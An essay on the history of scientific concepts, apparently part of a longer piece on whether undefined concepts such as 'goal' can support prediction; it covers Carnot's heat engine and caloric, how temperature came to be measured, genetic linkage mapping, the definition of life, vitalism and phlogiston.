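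Whewell was much less impressed by the rest of Laplace's caloric theory of gases, which he thought assumed too much for the number of laws it explained. Dividing the credit this way seems fair, because the calculation uses only the fact that air warms when compressed quickly, and the amount by which it warms. People could see this warming at work in a pneumatic tinder-box, a small pump that lights tinder by compressing air. MathPages' *The Speed of Sound* derives the same correction without caloric. In modern terms, compressing the air does work on it, and the work warms it. But Laplace found the right connection by thinking of heat as a fluid, and philosophers still argue about how much credit a false theory earns for such a success.

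### Carnot's engine

Carnot wanted to know whether there was a limit to how much steam engines could be improved. He thought an engine worked by letting caloric fall from a hot body to a cold one without using any of it up, much as a mill works by letting water fall. On his account, the power depended on the amount of caloric and the difference in temperature between the two bodies.

Carnot's argument begins with an ideal engine that never lets heat pass directly between bodies at noticeably different temperatures, since that would waste a temperature difference that could have produced work. Such an engine can also run backwards, using work to carry heat from the cold body to the hot one. Suppose someone invents a better engine, which gets more work from the same heat. Part of its work could drive the ideal engine backwards and return all the heat to the hot body. Some work would be left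 over, and the process could begin again. This would be perpetual motion, so no engine can do better than the ideal one. It also follows that the limit depends only on the two temperatures, not on whether the engine runs on steam, air or alcohol vapour.

In modern terms, an engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − T(cold)/T(hot) of the heat it takes in into work, with temperatures in kelvin, measured from absolute zero. For a hot body at 500 K and a cold one at 300 K, the limit is 1 − 300/500 = 0.4. An engine that takes in 1,000 joules of heat can then do at most 400 joules of work, and at least 600 joules must pass to the cold body.

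Carnot's limit is correct, but his proof contains a false premise. He assumed that all the heat entering the engine comes out at the cold end. To see what difference this makes, imagine that an inventor claims to get 500 joules of work from the same 1,000 joules of heat, and uses 400 of them to drive the ideal engine backwards. (Carnot didn't measure heat and work in the same unit, but doing so makes the comparison easier.)

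| | If heat is conserved, as Carnot assumed | In modern physics |
|---|---|---|
| The inventor's engine | 1,000 J leave the hot body, 1,000 J reach the cold body, and the engine does 500 J of work | 1,000 J leave the hot body, 500 J reach the cold body, and the engine does 500 J of work |
| The ideal engine, backwards | 400 J of work carry 1,000 J from the cold body to the hot one | 400 J of work take 600 J from the cold body and deliver 1,000 J to the hot one |
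| Left over | 100 J of work, from nothing | 100 J of work, from 100 J of heat that the cold body lost |

In the right-hand column, nobody has created any energy. So once physicists accept that engines consume heat, they can no longer rule out the inventor's machine on the grounds that work can't come from nothing, and they need a new argument for Carnot's conclusion.

### What Kelvin and Clausius kept

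The physicist William Thomson, who later became Lord Kelvin and defended a "vital principle", felt this difficulty most. By 1849 he knew that James Joule, an experimenter in Manchester, had produced heat by stirring fluids and by moving a wire near a magnet. If stirring creates heat, the total quantity of heat isn't fixed. Joule wanted to abandon Carnot's premise. In his paper on Carnot's theory that year, Kelvin agreed that the discoveries seemed to overturn the usual view, but he kept the premise as the most probable basis because giving it up would mean rebuilding the whole theory of heat.

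Kelvin also saw a puzzle that Joule's results didn't solve. When heat flows through a solid from its hot end to its cold end, it does no work, though an engine could have used the same heat to do some. He asked what had become of the work the engine could have done, since "no energy can be destroyed", and admitted that nobody could answer.

In *On the Moving Force of Heat* (1850), Rudolf Clausius doubted Carnot's claim that an engine loses no heat when it does work. According to *W. J. M. Rankine and the Rise of Thermodynamics*, he narrowly beat Kelvin to the solution, which was to replace the conservation of heat with what became the second law of thermodynamics. The historian Smith records that Clausius was responding to Kelvin's 1849 paper, and that Kelvin knew of Clausius's answer when he published his own theory in 1851.

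Clausius and Kelvin both kept the ideal engine that can run backwards, the impossibility of getting work from nothing, and the conclusion that the limit depends only on temperature. They replaced the premise that heat passes through an engine undiminished with Joule's principle that heat and work turn into each other at a fixed rate, and they added a new impossibility. Clausius stated that heat never passes from a colder body to a warmer one without some other change. Kelvin stated that no engine can do work simply by cooling a body below the temperature of the coldest things around it. Kelvin's version rules out the machine in the right-hand column of the table, because that machine only turns the cold body's heat into work.

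Several people stated the conservation of energy in the 1840s. One of them, Hermann von Helmholtz, took the impossibility of perpetual motion as a starting point and argued from it to the conservation of energy, rather than the other way around.

Carnot assumed that an engine gives out as much heat as it takes in. This false premise did little damage for so long because most steam engines of his day turned so little heat into work that the missing heat was hard to notice. He mentions an old engine at Chaillot that raised 22 tonnes of water by one metre for each kilogram of coal. By modern figures, that work equals less than 1% of the heat in the coal, so more than 99% of the heat still came out as heat.

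Treating heat as conserved caused even less error where the difference in temperature was tiny. In 1849 Kelvin's brother James used Carnot's reasoning to predict an effect nobody had observed, that pressure lowers the freezing point of water by about 0.0075 °C for each extra atmosphere. Water expands as it freezes and can lift a load. If it froze at the same temperature under a load as without one, people could get work from it without any heat passing from a hotter body to a colder one, which Carnot's reasoning ruled out. Kelvin soon confirmed the prediction by experiment. An ideal engine working across 0.0075 °C turns less than one part in 30,000 of its heat into work, so it hardly matters whether the calculation treats heat as conserved.

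This was an advance prediction of the kind Ngo asked Yudkowsky for, though it came from a theory with a false premise about heat. The part of the theory that produced it was the impossibility of perpetual motion, combined with measurements of how much water expands and how much heat it gives out when it freezes.

Carnot had begun to doubt his premise long before. In notes he never published, he wrote that heat is motion and that nothing in nature creates or destroys motive power. He estimated that, in modern units, the heat that warms a kilogram of water by one degree could lift a kilogram by 370 metres. The correct figure is about 427 metres.

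### Thermometers before temperature

Black, Laplace and Carnot all relied on thermometers, although nobody had a theory of what a thermometer measured. The philosopher Hasok Chang has studied how scientists came to trust the instruments.

Suppose someone marks thermometers filled with different liquids at the freezing and boiling points of water and divides the space between into a hundred equal degrees. The thermometers will agree at 0 and 100 but not in between. According to NYU lecture notes on Chang's book *Inventing Temperature*, when a mercury thermometer reads 50, one filled with alcohol reads 44 and one filled with water reads 26. To find out which is right, one would need to know how evenly each liquid expands as it gets hotter, but measuring that requires a thermometer one already trusts. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means concerning laws).

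One attempted solution was to mix equal amounts of hot and cold water and see which thermometer read halfway between the two starting temperatures. This test favoured mercury, but it assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature, which Carnot saw no reason to accept in advance.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures because different kinds of glass expanded differently. Air thermometers agreed much more closely, even when he varied the density of the air. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* calls this agreement a minimal condition for treating something as measurable at all, since one situation can't have several temperatures. The NYU notes point out that Regnault never established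 that air expands evenly, and that he tested for agreement only up to about 340 °C.

Potters needed to measure much higher temperatures than that. Josiah Wedgwood judged the heat of his kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. Chang argues that each of their methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's. But their methods agreed with one another and not with his. *On inventing temperature and the realness of properties*, a review of Chang's book, concludes that people should approach a new quantity in several ways and believe the methods that agree. This is sensible, though methods that share an assumption can share a mistake.

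Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Scientists start from a standard they know is imperfect, such as the feeling of warmth. They use it to build a better standard, then use the better one to correct the first. They never need a definition of temperature that is beyond doubt.

In 1848 Kelvin found a way to define temperature without choosing a substance. Carnot had shown that the limit on an engine's efficiency is the same whether its working substance is air, alcohol or mercury. In the version of the definition that physicists came to use, the ratio of two bodies' temperatures equals the ratio of the heat an ideal engine takes from one to the heat it gives the other. An ideal engine that takes in 1,000 joules and gives out 600 is working between temperatures in the ratio 5 to 3, such as 500 K and 300 K. People still measured temperature with real gases, but they could now work out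 how far each gas departed from the absolute scale.

### The pieces of "heat"

"Heat" survived all this, but only because physicists revised it heavily. They now use at least four concepts where Boerhaave had one:

- Temperature determines which way heat flows between two bodies.
- Heat, in the strict sense, is energy that passes from one body to another because their temperatures differ.
- Internal energy is the energy a body contains. Heating the body raises it, and so does stirring.
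- Entropy changes, in an ideal engine, by the heat that passes divided by the temperature at which it passes.

Physicists no longer ask how much heat a cup of tea contains, because heating the tea over a flame or stirring it with a spoon could have added the same energy. But Carnot was partly right about heat engines. He thought an ideal engine gave out as much heat as it took in, when it is the entropy that stays the same. If the engine takes in 1,000 joules of heat at 500 K, it takes in 1,000/500 = 2 joules per kelvin of entropy. It gives out 600 joules at 300 K, which is also 2 joules per kelvin. His comparison of the engine to a waterfall also holds if the falling quantity is entropy, because 2 joules per kelvin falling through 200 kelvins gives 400 joules of work.

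This history gives limited support to those who defend the use of undefined concepts. Black and Carnot made correct predictions without knowing what heat was, so people can reason about something before they have a finished theory of it. But they had thermometers that agreed well enough and a reliable way to compare quantities of heat. Carnot also relied on the impossibility of perpetual motion, which many people had good reason to disprove and no one had. Defenders of "goal" would need a way to measure goals, or a premise about them that had survived comparable attempts to refute it, to claim the same support.

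Even with good measurements, people could make mistakes when they applied the concept of heat in new conditions. Carnot wrote that nobody had ever questioned the conservation of heat, and that many experiments had confirmed it. The experiments confirmed it largely because heat does no work when people mix warm and cold liquids in a jar. Heat does do work in an engine, so it is not conserved there.

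## What gene, life and vital force show

Black and Carnot had thermometers, but geneticists had no instrument that could measure a gene. For about forty years after they adopted the idea, they didn't know what genes were made of. In that time they worked out where genes lie on chromosomes and predicted the results of new crosses, mostly by counting peas and flies.

### Counting peas

Gregor Mendel, a monk who had trained as a physicist, published his experiments on peas in 1866. According to Caltech's *The First Genetic-Linkage Map* (2013), he compiled pedigrees covering some 29,000 plants. He concluded that a plant carries two copies of a "factor" for each trait and passes on one of them at random. A plant with one factor for green pods and one for yellow has green pods, because green is dominant. A quarter of the offspring of two such plants get two yellow factors, so green pods outnumber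 yellow ones by three to one. With two independent traits, 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 of the offspring show both dominant forms, and the full ratio is 9:3:3:1.

Mendel could also test for factors he couldn't see. Among plants that show the dominant form, a third should carry two dominant factors and the rest only one, though they all look the same. In peas, round is dominant over wrinkled. Mendel grew 565 plants from round peas and let them fertilize themselves. About 188 should have produced only round peas, and 193 did. The other 372 produced both round and wrinkled ones.

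The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen named the factors "genes" in 1909. In a passage that Today in Science History reproduces, he called the word "fully free from every hypothesis" and meant it to imply nothing about what genes are. Portin, a geneticist who has written a history of the concept, explains that Johannsen wanted people to treat genes as units for calculation. But the word did come with a hypothesis about how genes behave, since Johannsen said they were separable and therefore independent of one another.

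William Bateson and Reginald Punnett already had evidence that traits are not always inherited independently. In 1905 they crossed sweet peas that had purple flowers and long pollen with ones that had red flowers and round pollen. Two generations later, under the 9:3:3:1 ratio for independent traits, they expected 27 plants with red flowers and round pollen but counted 85. They expected 80 with purple flowers and round pollen but counted 19. The original combinations of flower color and pollen shape had tended to stay together.

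### From frequencies to distances

Thomas Hunt Morgan, who bred fruit flies at Columbia University, explained this in 1911. Chromosomes come in pairs, and before an egg forms, the two members of a pair can twist together and exchange pieces. Two factors on the same chromosome stay together unless an exchange happens between them, which is less likely if they are close together.

Morgan gave his figures to an undergraduate, Alfred Sturtevant, who turned them into a map that night. Sturtevant published an expanded version in *The linear arrangement of six sex-linked factors in drosophila* (1913). For each pair of factors, he divided the number of offspring with a new combination by the total number, and treated each 1% as one unit of distance. If three factors A, B and C lie on a line in that order, the distance from A to C should be the sum of the distances from A to B and from B to C.

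His factor B affected body colour; C, O and P affected eye colour; and R and M affected the wings. Nobody had ever seen C and O separate, so he gave them a single position, CO. The order was B, CO, P, R, M. The last column of this table gives the sum of the shorter distances that make up each longer one.

| Pair | Flies with a new combination | Frequency | Sum of shorter distances |
|---|---|---|---|
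| B and CO | 214 of 21,736 | 1.0% | |
| CO and P | 471 of 1,584 | 29.7% | |
| P and R | 17 of 573 | 3.0% | |
| P and M | 109 of 405 | 26.9% | |
| B and P | 1,464 of 4,551 | 32.2% | 1.0 + 29.7 = 30.7 |
| CO and R | 2,062 of 6,116 | 33.7% | 29.7 + 3.0 = 32.7 |
| B and R | 115 of 324 | 35.5% | 1.0 + 29.7 + 3.0 = 33.7 |
| CO and M | 406 of 898 | 45.2% | 29.7 + 26.9 = 56.6 |
| B and M | 260 of 693 | 37.6% | 1.0 + 29.7 + 26.9 = 57.6 |

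For example, someone who added the rate at which CO separates from P to the rate at which P separates from R would predict that CO separates from R in 32.7% of flies. The real figure was 33.7%. Such sums work well for B, CO, P and R but badly for pairs that include M, at the far end of the map.

Sturtevant recognized that this happens because a chromosome can exchange pieces twice, once between CO and P and again between P and M. The second exchange brings CO and M back together, so the fly looks as though no exchange had happened between them. If the two exchanges were independent, both would occur in 0.297 × 0.269, or about 8%, of eggs. Each double exchange is counted in the distance from CO to P and again in the distance from P to M, but not in the frequency for CO and M. The sum of the two distances is therefore about 16 percentage points too high, and correcting it lowers the prediction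 from 56.6% to 40.6%.

The observed 45.2% lies between these two figures because one exchange makes another nearby less likely, an effect called interference. *Genetic Interference* reports Sturtevant's finding that an exchange between the factors for yellow body and white eyes occurred in 1 egg in 69 when there was no exchange in the neighbouring stretch, but in only 1 in 441 when there was.

In 1919, J. B. S. Haldane published a general formula for the case without interference, which *multilocus recombination frequencies* gives as w = −½ ln(1 − 2θ), where θ is the frequency with which two factors separate and w is the average number of exchanges between them. However large w becomes, θ never exceeds 50%, the frequency with which factors on different chromosomes separate.

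The counts were rough. B and CO are only one unit apart, so they should separate from M about equally often, but the table gives 37.6% for one and 45.2% for the other. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. Perhaps some kinds of fly died more often before anyone could count them.

Muller (1916) pointed out in *The Mechanism of Crossing-Over* that if the factors had no linear arrangement, you couldn't reliably infer the third frequency from the other two. Bateson, who didn't connect the factors with chromosomes, thought that cells carrying some combinations multiplied more than others. He could choose rates of multiplication to fit any one cross, but his account didn't explain why the frequencies should add up.

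Sturtevant already had the counts that he compared with his sums, so the table tests his idea but makes no advance predictions. The chromosome theory did predict something in advance. Fruit flies have four pairs of chromosomes, one of them very small, so their factors should fall into four linked groups. By 1913 the many known factors fell into only three. The next year Muller found a factor for bent wings that belonged to none of them, and a colleague soon found a second factor in the same new group.

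Much later, biologists could read the positions of these genes directly from DNA. *Non-uniform chromosomal SNP density biases sites of meiotic crossovers in Drosophila melanogaster* (2026) compares the two sets of positions along the central region of the fruit fly's X chromosome. Plotted against each other, they fall almost exactly on a straight line, with an r² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit.

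As late as 1934, Morgan said in his Nobel lecture that geneticists didn't agree about whether genes were "real or purely fictitious". He thought the answer made no difference to their experiments. That was true of Sturtevant's map, which only required genes to behave like points on a line.

### The gene comes apart

Portin explains that geneticists in Morgan's time had four ways to pick out a gene. It was the smallest unit that parents pass on, the smallest that chromosomes exchange, the smallest that can mutate, and the smallest that has a function. They believed all four picked out the same thing.

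In the 1950s, the American biologist Seymour Benzer showed that a single gene can mutate at many different sites, and that recombination can occur between them. He used a virus that infects bacteria, and studied mutants with damage in a small region called rII. These mutants multiply in one strain of bacteria, B, but not in another, K. Benzer infected strain B with two different mutants at once, so that their DNA could recombine, and then put the offspring on strain K. Only a virus with an undamaged rII region could grow there, so he could find a single recombinant among millions of offspring. Morgan would have needed millions of flies to detect recombination that rare.

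Benzer found exchanges within what geneticists had considered one gene. The smallest units of exchange and mutation were each no more than a few letters of DNA long. To find the units of function, he infected strain K with two mutants at once. If the mutants had damage in different units, each supplied what the other lacked, and both could grow. The rII mutants fell into two groups, so the region contained two functional units, each hundreds of letters long or more. He called the unit of function the cistron, the unit of exchange the recon, and the unit of mutation the muton.

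Biologists mostly went on using "gene" for something like the cistron, but that meaning also became complicated. A cell can cut the copy it makes of a gene into pieces and join them in different ways. One fruit fly gene, *Dscam*, has four places where the cell includes one piece from a set of options. The sets have 12, 48, 33 and 2 options, which allows 38,016 different proteins. Genes can also overlap, and some produce working RNA but no protein.

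In *What is a gene, post-ENCODE?*, Gerstein and colleagues (2007) tried to write a definition that would cover all this. The pilot study for ENCODE, a project to catalogue the working parts of the human genome, had found many overlapping products in the 1% it examined. They proposed that a gene is "a union of genomic sequences encoding a coherent set of potentially overlapping functional products". Ten years later, in *The Evolving Definition of the Term "Gene"*, Portin and Adam Wilkins proposed a different definition that includes a gene's part in the networks through which genes regulate one another. Neither has become the definition that all biologists use, and researchers who count human genes still have to choose rules for what to count.

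So the gene is a case of revision. It also shows that people can learn more about something while agreeing less on how to define it. Sturtevant's map still held after Benzer's work, because a few hundred letters of DNA are practically a point on the scale of whole chromosomes. But a prediction that relied on genes being indivisible would have failed.

### Fitness without a formula

Ngo gave evolutionary fitness as his example of a concept that no simple formula derives from an organism's traits. Population geneticists still do many exact calculations with it. They assign a fitness to each genotype (the combination of gene variants an organism carries) and work out how common each variant will become.

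Sickle-cell disease is the standard example. People with two copies of the sickle variant, S, become seriously ill. People with one copy and one of the usual variant, A, are mostly healthy and have some protection against malaria. Suppose that, where malaria is common, the relative fitnesses are 0.9 for AA, 1 for AS and 0.1 for SS. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) Let q be the proportion of gene copies that are S. An A copy is paired with another A with probability 1 − q and with an S with probability q, so its average fitness is 0.9(1 − q) + q. An S copy's average fitness is (1 − q) + 0.1q. The proportions stop changing when these are equal:

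0.9(1 − q) + q = (1 − q) + 0.1q, which gives q = 0.1.

So S should settle at 10% of gene copies, even though having two copies of it is nearly always fatal. Where there is no malaria, AA people have no disadvantage, so S should slowly become rarer.

Biologists can't derive the three fitnesses from the mathematics. They have to measure them, or at least find out why they differ. In 1954 Anthony Allison reported testing children in Uganda for malaria parasites. He found them in 12 of the 43 children who carried the sickle variant (28%) and in 113 of the 247 who didn't (46%).

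Susan Mills and John Beatty's *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* (1979) defines fitness as an organism's tendency to leave offspring, which can differ from the number it actually leaves because of luck. If lightning kills one of two identical twins, the survivor was not fitter. This definition answers philosophers' worry that fitness explains nothing, because if "the fittest" just means those who leave the most offspring, then "the fittest leave the most offspring" is true by definition. Similarly, if a system's goal were just whatever it ends up doing, every rock would have one, so a definition of "goal" must allow a system to miss its goal.

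Biologists can therefore use fitness in calculations under fairly specific conditions, with values estimated under those conditions. Nobody could use the Ugandan figures to predict the fitness of a different gene, or of the same gene in Norway.

### Life, with no agreed definition

Biologists have never agreed on a definition of life. In 2011, Edward Trifonov analysed the wording of 123 definitions. The disagreement has slowed biology very little. Someone can study how yeast divides without deciding whether viruses are alive.

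John von Neumann, who had helped to prove the theorem about utility, made progress by replacing "life" with a narrower question. In a 1948 lecture, he asked how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. One might think that the machine could carry a complete description of itself, but the description would be part of the machine. It would therefore have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end. His solution has four parts:

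1. A builder makes any machine from a description of it.
2. A copier duplicates any description without acting on it, much as a photocopier duplicates a manual that it can't follow.
3. A controller first makes the builder carry out the description, then makes the copier duplicate it, and puts the duplicate into the new machine.
4. The description covers the builder, the copier and the controller. It doesn't need to cover itself, because the copier takes care of that.

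The machine uses its description both as instructions and as something to copy. Von Neumann compared the description to genes. Every later generation would inherit a random change to the description, like a mutation, but would not inherit damage to the builder.

James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA five years later. Cells do use DNA in both ways. They copy it when they divide, and they follow it to make proteins, including the proteins that copy it.

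This was impressive reasoning from a concept that had no agreed definition, but it had limits. It showed that one design would work, not that every self-reproducing machine must use it. Richard Laing later worked out designs in which a machine inspects its own parts and needs no stored description. Biologists also discovered what DNA does largely without von Neumann's help. And his argument used "a machine that builds a copy of itself" as its premise rather than "life". That phrase is exact enough to reason about, but it doesn't mean the same thing as "life", since a mule is alive and can't reproduce.

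In *Defining 'Life'* (2002), Carol Cleland and Christopher Chyba argue that it is too early to define life. They compare the problem to defining water before chemists knew about molecules. People could list water's properties, such as being wet, clear and a good solvent, but some acids have those too, and muddy water isn't clear. They needed a theory of matter to discover that water is H₂O, and couldn't have learned it by thinking about the word. A theory of life is particularly hard to develop because all known life has a common ancestor, so biologists have only one example. They can't tell which of its features all life must have and which are accidents of its history on Earth.

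Edouard Machery (2012), in *Why I stopped worrying about the definition of life... and why you should as well*, thinks the search for a definition of life is misguided. Attempts to define the everyday concept will probably fail, because psychologists have found that everyday concepts rarely have definitions. Anyone who wants a scientific definition has to choose between fields. Evolutionary biologists, molecular biologists and artificial life researchers want one for different reasons, and Machery sees no reason to expect them to agree. Carnap would probably not have minded, since he allowed a loose concept to have several exact replacements.

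Biologists now know the DNA sequences of genes, but they still define "gene" in several ways. This gives some reason to doubt the idea, suggested by Cleland and Chyba's comparison with water, that more knowledge will produce one right answer.

In 1976, though, the lack of an agreed definition did harm. NASA landed two Viking spacecraft on Mars, each carrying experiments to look for life in the soil. In Gilbert Levin's experiment, the lander added a drop of nutrients containing radioactive carbon to a soil sample. Microbes that consumed the nutrients would give off radioactive gas. The soil did give off gas, but almost none when the lander heated a sample to 160 °C before adding the nutrients. By the standards set before the mission, this counted as a sign of life.

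But a second helping of nutrients produced no new burst of gas, and a separate instrument found no organic molecules from Mars. Levin's experiment tested for life by checking whether anything in the soil consumed food, while the other instrument tested for the carbon compounds that living things are made of. The scientists hadn't settled what to conclude if the two results conflicted. Most concluded that a reactive chemical in the soil had broken down the nutrients, but Levin maintained until his death in 2021 that he had probably found microbes.

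A better definition of life would not have settled everything, because the Viking scientists also knew too little about Martian soil. In 2008 another lander, Phoenix, found perchlorate, a salt that can destroy organic molecules when heated. Viking's instrument had heated its samples, so its failure to find organic molecules was weaker evidence than it had seemed. Biologists on Earth can usually ignore the definition because they already know that yeast, for example, is alive, but the Viking scientists were trying to find out whether anything on Mars was.

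### What vital force predicted

Believers in a vital force disagreed about what it did. Some of their claims were testable, and experimenters tested them over the nineteenth century.

One vitalist claim was that chemists could not make the compounds of living bodies from mineral ingredients. In 1828 Friedrich Wöhler tried to make ammonium cyanate and got urea, a substance in urine. He wrote to his teacher Jöns Jacob Berzelius that he could make it without a kidney. The usual story is that this refuted the claim, but Peter Ramberg (2000), in *The Death of Vitalism and the Birth of Organic Chemistry*, treats the story that it killed vitalism as a legend. Later chemists liked the story as a founding event for their subject, and popular writers made it more dramatic. Chemists in 1828 were at least as interested in urea and ammonium cyanate being different substances with the same atoms in the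 same proportions.

Wöhler himself saw a gap in the case against vital force. Chemists made cyanates from animal materials such as horn and blood, so a vitalist could say that Wöhler's ingredients were not really mineral. Hermann Kolbe answered that objection for another compound in 1845, when he made acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, from carbon in a series of steps. By then, a growing number of such syntheses was weakening the view that only living things could make organic compounds. Wöhler's result weakened the claim that only a living body could make urea, but not the claim that a vital force organizes these compounds into a living animal.

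The vital force might instead have supplied energy. Helmholtz saw that an animal with such a force would be a perpetual motion machine. In 1894 the German physiologist Max Rubner published a careful test. He kept dogs in a calorimeter, a chamber that measured the heat they gave off. He used what they ate and excreted to calculate how much energy their bodies had released from food and their own tissues.

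In one 12-day run on meat and fat, the calculated heat was 3,985 kilocalories and the measured heat was 3,958, a difference of 0.7%. The worst match was in a two-day fast, with 1,091 kilocalories calculated and 1,057 measured. Over seven runs totaling 45 days, the measured heat averaged 0.47% below the calculated heat. If a vital force added energy, it added too little for Rubner to detect.

Louis Pasteur had linked fermentation to living yeast. In 1897 Eduard Buchner ground yeast with sand, squeezed out the juice, and found that the juice alone turned sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide.

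### Driesch's sea urchins

The best case for a vital force came from an experiment by Hans Driesch whose result surprised him. In 1888 Wilhelm Roux had killed one cell of a two-cell frog embryo with a hot needle, and the other cell grew into half an embryo. This suggested that each cell was like one part of a machine. In 1891 Driesch shook two-cell sea urchin embryos until the cells separated. He expected two half-larvae, but a separated cell could grow into a complete but smaller larva.

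Driesch eventually concluded that no machine could do this, because nobody can cut a machine in two and get two smaller working machines. He thought something else had to guide development toward a whole organism, and he called it entelechy, a word from Aristotle. He said that entelechy only held back some of the chemical reactions that might otherwise occur. By his account it was not a form of energy and did no work, so Rubner's measurements were no evidence against it.

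Von Neumann's design shows the flaw in Driesch's argument. If every part of a machine contains the full description, then either half has the instructions to build the whole. Each cell of a sea urchin embryo has a complete set of chromosomes. Cells also respond to signals from their neighbours, so a cell without its neighbour can develop differently. Driesch's result and his objection to the machines he had in mind were sound, but he wrongly assumed that nobody would think of another kind of machine.

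From the late 1920s, Sven Hörstadius cut sea urchin embryos in the other direction, separating top from bottom. The top halves typically became hollow balls of cells with no gut. Researchers could explain this by differences in the material at the two ends of the egg. Entelechy gave them no reason to expect that an embryo's ability to form a whole larva would depend on the direction of the cut.

Driesch was lecturing on entelechy in 1907 and 1908, just before Johannsen coined "gene". Both were posited causes that nobody had seen. But Sturtevant's account required genes to have fixed positions on a line, and data from a few hundred flies could have shown that they didn't. When later work showed that genes were divisible, overlapping or spread out, biologists changed their account of what a gene is and kept what breeding experiments had established about what it does. The only fixed claim about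 entelechy was that it produced whatever an embryo did, so no experiment could correct the concept, and embryologists found they could do without it.

The concept of life never depended on any of these causes. Rubner's and Buchner's experiments did not change whether mice and yeast count as alive. People who deny that there is a vital force reject only one explanation of what mice and yeast do.

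## Did phlogiston and the ether fail to predict

Phlogiston and the ether both led scientists to make correct predictions in advance. Yudkowsky thought that phlogiston was as empty as entelechy, which nobody could use to predict a result that an experiment might contradict. Many people assume the same of the ether.

### One substance for burning, rusting and breathing

The German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl developed the theory of phlogiston in the early eighteenth century and took the name from a Greek word for "combustible". He held that anything that can burn contains phlogiston and gives it off when it burns. In his theory, a rusting metal also gives off phlogiston, but more slowly, and leaves a powder that chemists called a calx. Later chemists explained breathing as the body getting rid of phlogiston through the lungs.

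Phlogiston theory explained why a candle goes out in a closed jar. The flame releases phlogiston until the air can hold no more, and a mouse suffocates in the same air because it can't get rid of its own phlogiston. It also explained smelting. Charcoal burns almost completely away, so it must be rich in phlogiston. When someone heats a calx with charcoal, the phlogiston passes into the calx and turns it back into metal.

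Phlogiston theorists saw that a rusting nail, a burning candle and a breathing mouse have something in common, which isn't obvious. Modern chemists agree, though they think all three take oxygen from the air instead of adding phlogiston to it.

In August 1774 the English chemist Joseph Priestley heated the red calx of mercury and collected a gas that was, by his own test, four or five times better than ordinary air. He called the gas, now known as oxygen, "dephlogisticated air" because, according to phlogiston theory, air with little phlogiston in it could absorb more from a flame. The theory might have led him to look for such a gas, but he used it only to explain the gas after he had found it. Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms* reproduces a passage in which he admits that he had "no idea that such a composition was possible".

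### Lead calx under a burning lens

In 1766 Henry Cavendish isolated a gas he called inflammable air, now called hydrogen, and identified it with phlogiston. If Cavendish was right, a calx should absorb inflammable air and turn into metal with no charcoal present. Priestley later made this prediction before testing it.

Priestley put calx of lead in a glass vessel full of inflammable air, standing over water, and heated it with sunlight focused through a large lens. The calx turned into lead, and the water rose in the vessel as the gas disappeared. In 1783 he wrote that he could not doubt that the calx was "actually imbibing something from the air". Chang's *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* credits the philosopher Alan Musgrave with recognizing the importance of this success. In 1782, Priestley had told the potter Josiah Wedgwood that their friends in Birmingham's Lunar Society had almost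 given up phlogiston until his recent experiments seemed to re-establish it.

Hydrogen does turn lead calx into lead, but it doesn't enter the metal. It takes oxygen out of the calx and forms water, which Priestley didn't notice at first because he was working over water. A calculation with modern atomic weights shows how far apart the two accounts are for 100 grams of red lead, the calx he used:

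| | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| If the calx absorbs the gas | 100 g of calx, 1.2 g of inflammable air | 101.2 g of lead |
| In modern chemistry | 100 g of calx, 1.2 g of hydrogen | 90.7 g of lead, 10.5 g of water |

Priestley repeated the experiment over mercury and found the water. So he had correctly predicted that the calx would turn into metal and that the gas would disappear, but he was wrong about where the gas went.

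### What the balance showed

Early in 1772, before Priestley found oxygen, the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier learned from a colleague that metals get heavier when they turn into calxes. This is hard to explain if they are losing phlogiston. Lavoisier burned phosphorus and sulphur in a closed vessel over water, and found that they gained weight while the volume of air shrank. According to *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution* (Kusch, 2015), his account changed over three sealed notes he left with the French Academy. In the first he claimed that phosphorus absorbs air as it burns, and in the second that it also releases phlogiston. In the third he suggested that the result could be explained without phlogiston.

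A few of phlogiston's defenders answered that it had negative weight. Most accepted that a burning body takes in something from the air, but said it also gives off phlogiston. The Irish chemist Richard Kirwan thought inflammable air was phlogiston, and that it combined with oxygen to make fixed air (carbon dioxide), which a calx could contain. But Cavendish had exploded the same two gases and got water. Kirwan replied that the product depended on the temperature. Chemists then found that they could get fixed air from a calx only if it contained carbon as an impurity. Kirwan gave up his theory in 1791, saying he knew of "no clear and decisive experiment" in which fixed air formed as he had claimed.

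Cavendish's own version was much better. He proposed that oxygen is water that lacks phlogiston, and that hydrogen is water with extra phlogiston. Write W for water, φ for phlogiston and M for a metal. Oxygen is then W − φ, and hydrogen is W + φ. When a metal turns into a calx, it gives up its phlogiston and takes in water:

M + (W − φ) → (M − φ) + W

In Cavendish's version of phlogiston theory, the calx is heavier than the metal because it contains water. Hydrogen is water with added phlogiston (W + φ), and oxygen is water lacking phlogiston (W − φ), so exploding them together makes water (2W), which is what Cavendish found.

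In 1785 Lavoisier staged a public demonstration to show that water is a compound. He passed steam through a red-hot gun barrel full of iron filings, collected the hydrogen that came out, and weighed everything. He concluded that a pound of water contains 0.86866273 pounds of oxygen and 0.13133727 pounds of hydrogen. The modern figures are about 0.888 and 0.112, so he was right that water is a compound, but his measurements were much less accurate than eight decimal places suggest. Cavendish's version of the phlogiston theory also explains the hydrogen. In that version, the iron gives its phlogiston to some of the water, which leaves as hydrogen, and the iron absorbs more water.

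Musgrave argued that believers in phlogiston stopped making successful new predictions after 1783, while Lavoisier's followers made some. Chang replies that the successes Musgrave credits to Lavoisier also followed from Cavendish's version of the phlogiston theory. He adds that Lavoisier made some bad predictions of his own. Lavoisier gave oxygen a name that means "acid-former" because he believed every acid contains it, so he expected hydrogen to produce an acid when it burned. He tried to make this acid in 1777 and again in 1781–82, without success, and overlooked the water that the burning produced. He also predicted that chemists would extract oxygen from muriatic acid, now called hydrochloric acid, which contains none. Chemists kept the concept of oxygen despite these mistakes.

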